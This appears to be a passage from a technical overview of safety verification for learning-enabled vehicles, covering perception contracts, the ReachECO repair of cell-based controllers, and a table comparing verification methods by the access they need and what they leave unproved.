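A contract also covers only the environments it names. Miao and colleagues assume that experts can list the factors that matter most, such as rain and fog. Zheng and colleagues add that a component should be able to report "unknown" when its assumptions no longer hold, so the rest of the system can react instead of relying on a bad output.

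Miao and colleagues also use the idea while the car is driving. The true distance to the vehicle ahead is unknown, so their program computes all the distances that could have produced the detector's output and acts on the most dangerous one. If the detector reports 20 m, and past data from similar fog show that the true distance can be anything from 14 to 23 m, the car drives as if the distance were 14 m.

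Miao and colleagues tested the correction in 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the original system had violated its safety requirement. With the correction, the car stayed safe in 33 of them and took only 2.8% longer on average in the corrected scenarios. They attribute the other 12 failures to imperfect conformance, meaning that the estimated ranges did not always include the true distance. They had learned these ranges from data with a neural network that also estimates its own uncertainty. Because the original system had failed in all 45 scenarios, the result doesn't show whether the correction could cause failures in scenarios that were previously safe, for example by making the car brake in front of a lorry.

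Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, used the same approach to land a small, real quadcopter safely on a pad, a task that failed without the learned ranges. These ranges contain the true value "with high probability", which can be misleading over a whole flight. If each of 200 images has a 99% chance of a correct range and the errors are independent, only about 13% of flights will have no wrong range.

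### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

The contract for the braking car was easy to prove. With a learned controller, the proof may well fail, leaving it undecided whether the system is safe. The analyst can still see where the computed set first reached an unsafe state. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use this information to change the controller in a few places, with a method called ReachECO.

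Their controllers divide the possible states into cells, such as a small range of distances combined with a small range of speeds, and give one command per cell. The repair works as follows:

1. The program calculates which states the system can reach, step by step.
2. If a step could lead to an unsafe state, it looks for a different command in that cell that avoids this.
3. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for a command there that keeps the system safe for two steps, then three, and so on.
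4. It combines the changes so that each cell still has only one command, and repeats the calculation from the earliest step that a change affects.

Suppose a car approaches a wall at 10 m/s and its controller gives one command per second. At 5 m from the wall, no command can prevent a crash, because the car needs 8.3 m to stop. Forbidding the dangerous command there would be too late, so the program goes back to the previous cell, at 15 m, and replaces "keep going" with "brake".

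In one experiment, a simulated vehicle had to steer around an obstacle to a goal. Its controller had no unsafe runs in 1,000 random simulations, but formal verification couldn't prove it safe and found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed the commands in 39 cells, which took 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed verification.

This doesn't show that the original controller was dangerous. The simulations may have missed a rare failure, since a thousand passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. Alternatively, the violation may come only from over-approximation. Kresse and colleagues leave both explanations open. An analyst can investigate by starting a few hundred simulations from states near the 39 cells. If some end in a collision, she still has to check whether the vehicle can reach those states from a normal start.

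Unlike retraining, the repair also keeps most of the old test results valid. It changes the controller's behavior only in the 39 cells, so if the simulator is repeatable, a recorded run that never entered one of them would turn out the same. The analyst needs to repeat only the runs that did.

In a second experiment, Kresse and colleagues repaired five controllers that follow another car. All five passed the proof, and their average driving score rose from 2,434 to 3,861. For comparison, they gave ordinary networks 200,000 further training steps with a reward for safety. None of these became completely safe even in simulation, and some drove much worse than before.

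So far this works only for systems with few state variables and for controllers built from cells. These controllers also receive exact distances and speeds. If they relied on a camera and a detector instead, the analyst would also need a perception contract, and the repair would have to keep the car safe for every output the contract allows.

### Choosing a combination

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow in which engineers attempt a formal proof only after their searches no longer find errors. This order is sensible because no program can prove a false property, and a search often finds a counterexample in much less time than a failed proof takes.

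The remaining choices often depend on what the analyst can access. If a supplier keeps the detector's weights secret, she can't use bound propagation, but she can still run the detector on images of her choice. If she doesn't know how the planner works, she can't prove that it respects a perception contract and can only run closed-loop tests. For the car with the pedestrian detector, she might search for failures first, then prove the contract for the planner and the brakes, and spend most of her remaining time testing whether the detector meets it.

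| Claim wanted | Access needed | Method | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| This component can make the car fail | A simulator, and a way to run the component on chosen images | Compositional falsification | That there are no other failures |
| The failure probability over a stated period is below a limit | Representative labelled images, and simple models of the controller and the motion | Error tables and a probabilistic model | That errors follow the tables and successive errors are independent |
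| The car is safe as long as perception errors stay within a limit | Equations for the controller and the car, and perception outputs with the true values | Perception contract | That the errors stay within the limit in every permitted environment |
| The steering error stays within a limit for all blends of two images | The network's weights, and pairs of images from the same viewpoint | Bound propagation | That the car stays in its lane, and that blends resemble real conditions |
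| The controller avoids unsafe states from every listed start | A controller built from cells, permission to change it, and equations of motion | Reachability analysis with repair | That the measurements and equations are accurate |
| The failure rate in real use is below a limit | A closed-loop simulator and the operational profile | Random tests | That the simulator and the profile match real use |
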